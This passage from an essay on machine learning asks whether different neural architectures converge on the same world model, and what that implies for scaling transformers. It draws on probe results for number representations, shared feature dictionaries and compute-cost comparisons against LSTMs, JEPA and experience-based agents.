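The first step assumes that models converge because they capture the structure of the world, but they may only be capturing regularities in their shared training text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how networks represent the numbers from 0 to 999. It found that the representations in transformers, recurrent networks and older word-embedding methods contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so 17 has something in common with 27 and 37. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training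 text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

They then replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text still developed the patterns, although the numbers no longer had any connection with the words around them. Networks can therefore share these patterns without sharing an understanding of numbers, because the frequencies alone are enough to produce them.

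The best reply is that networks learn more than this from real text. A linear probe could recover a number's last digit from a transformer trained on the original text, but not from one trained on the randomised text. The first transformer was also much faster at learning to add long numbers. Text is a product of the world, so a model that learns how numbers relate to the surrounding text may also learn something about quantities.

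Even so, Betker's version of convergence creates a problem for the fourth step. If every architecture ends up as a faithful model of its dataset, it also inherits the dataset's gaps. LeCun objects that text contains too little of the physical world, and Silver and Sutton object that human data lack discoveries nobody has made. All three could accept everything Betker says and keep their objections. A defender of transformers can answer that developers are free to change the data and keep the network, as in V-JEPA 2, which trains a transformer on video. But a defender who answers this way gives up the claim that predicting more text is enough.

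### Similar representations, different abilities

Fu and colleagues also trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens. AdamW, like Muon, is a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. The table shows how often a probe identified a number's last digit, converted from published scores that correct for guessing.

| Network | With AdamW | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75% | 87% |
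| Gated DeltaNet | 73% | 80% |
| Mamba-2 | 82% | 79% |
| LSTM | About 10% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

The LSTM had a stronger ten-number pattern than the transformer, but the probe did no better than chance on it. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the ten groups overlapped. Two networks can therefore look alike on one measure even when only one represents the information in a usable form.

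With residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the LSTM learned the last digits too. This repair changed the architecture, so the architecture did determine what the network learned, although a supporter of convergence can say that a simple repair was enough to remove the difference. The strong scaling hypothesis allows architecture to matter in this way, because it applies only once someone has found a scalable architecture. The modern designs in the table learned similar things, but that doesn't mean every network would.

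Networks may also use the same features differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary of features for four transformers from different companies and institutes. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in their activity as separate dictionaries did. When frozen and connected to a hybrid model in which three-quarters of the blocks use linear attention, it worked about 97% as well as a dictionary made for that model. Because the training explicitly encouraged the transformers to share features, this shows that a common vocabulary is possible, not that they all found it independently. Scores measuring what the features did in each transformer correlated at only about 0.5 between models.

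The earlier experiments also suggest that a network needs procedures for finding and using information as well as a good representation of it. Allen-Zhu's recurrent models matched transformers on tests of knowledge but could not reliably recall a birth year from a few pages earlier, and the taxi model made illegal turns despite its accurate map.

Huh and colleagues could reply that they expect convergence only among models that are competent at many tasks, so a model that fails at recall has not finished converging. This reply defends the hypothesis but makes it less useful for the argument about architecture, because if convergence comes only with competence, it can't be a reason to expect that transformers will become competent.

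### When the price is too high

Under the third step, architectures differ only in the resources they need, but some need more than any computer can provide. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that would eventually reach the shared model too, but no computer can run it.

Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, are a more practical example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a large 2023 budget, an LSTM needs 352 times as much computation as a transformer. At that ratio, a transformer's three-month training run would take an LSTM 88 years on the same hardware. The gap would probably be wider at larger budgets. Branwen may be right that recurrent networks would have worked in principle, but a company that had insisted on LSTMs would have fallen far behind.

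The same could happen to transformers if a rival's advantage grew with scale. For now, the best reply is that the measured advantage of hybrids is only about 1.5- to 2-fold, and a rich company can afford the difference. This reply is good, but it relies on cost measurements and would be just as good if the models had nothing in common. If a much cheaper rival appeared, convergence would be a reason to switch, since the company would get the same model for less money.

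Architectures may also differ in how much data they need, and a company can't always get more. Two systems that converge given unlimited data might not learn equally well from the few hundred recorded cases of a new disease.

### The same argument for JEPA and learning from experience

A supporter of LeCun could replace "transformers" with "JEPA" in all four steps. Huh and colleagues' proof for an idealised world covers any kind of observation that preserves the relevant information, so by their reasoning a system trained on video should approach the same model as one trained on text. An agent that learns from its own actions could also reach that model, and Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that it must acquire a world model if it becomes general enough. Convergence therefore gives no reason to prefer language models to either alternative.

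Huh and colleagues also list cases where they do not expect convergence or have not yet seen it. Systems built for one narrow task may rely on shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. In robotics, researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world. Huh and colleagues attribute this partly to slow, expensive hardware, which limits the amount of data. There is therefore little evidence of convergence in robotics, the field that matters most to LeCun.

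A shared world model also would not answer every objection to current systems. Sutton objects that language models stop learning once their training ends. Suppose a language model and the kind of agent he wants had identical models of the world when the language model's training ended. If the language model's parameters then stayed fixed while the agent's kept changing, their world models would soon differ.

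A defender of transformers can still argue that if different architectures learn the same model of the world, it makes sense to use the one that already works. Companies have the chips, the software and years of experience with transformers, so a rival would have to be much better to justify starting again. Some of this lead may be luck, since designs that suit the available chips are more likely to succeed, but switching would still be expensive. That is a good reason for a company to use transformers in its next model, but a weaker reason to neglect research on alternatives. Convergence also makes that research less risky, since a rival that scales well should learn the same model of the world and might need much less data to do so.
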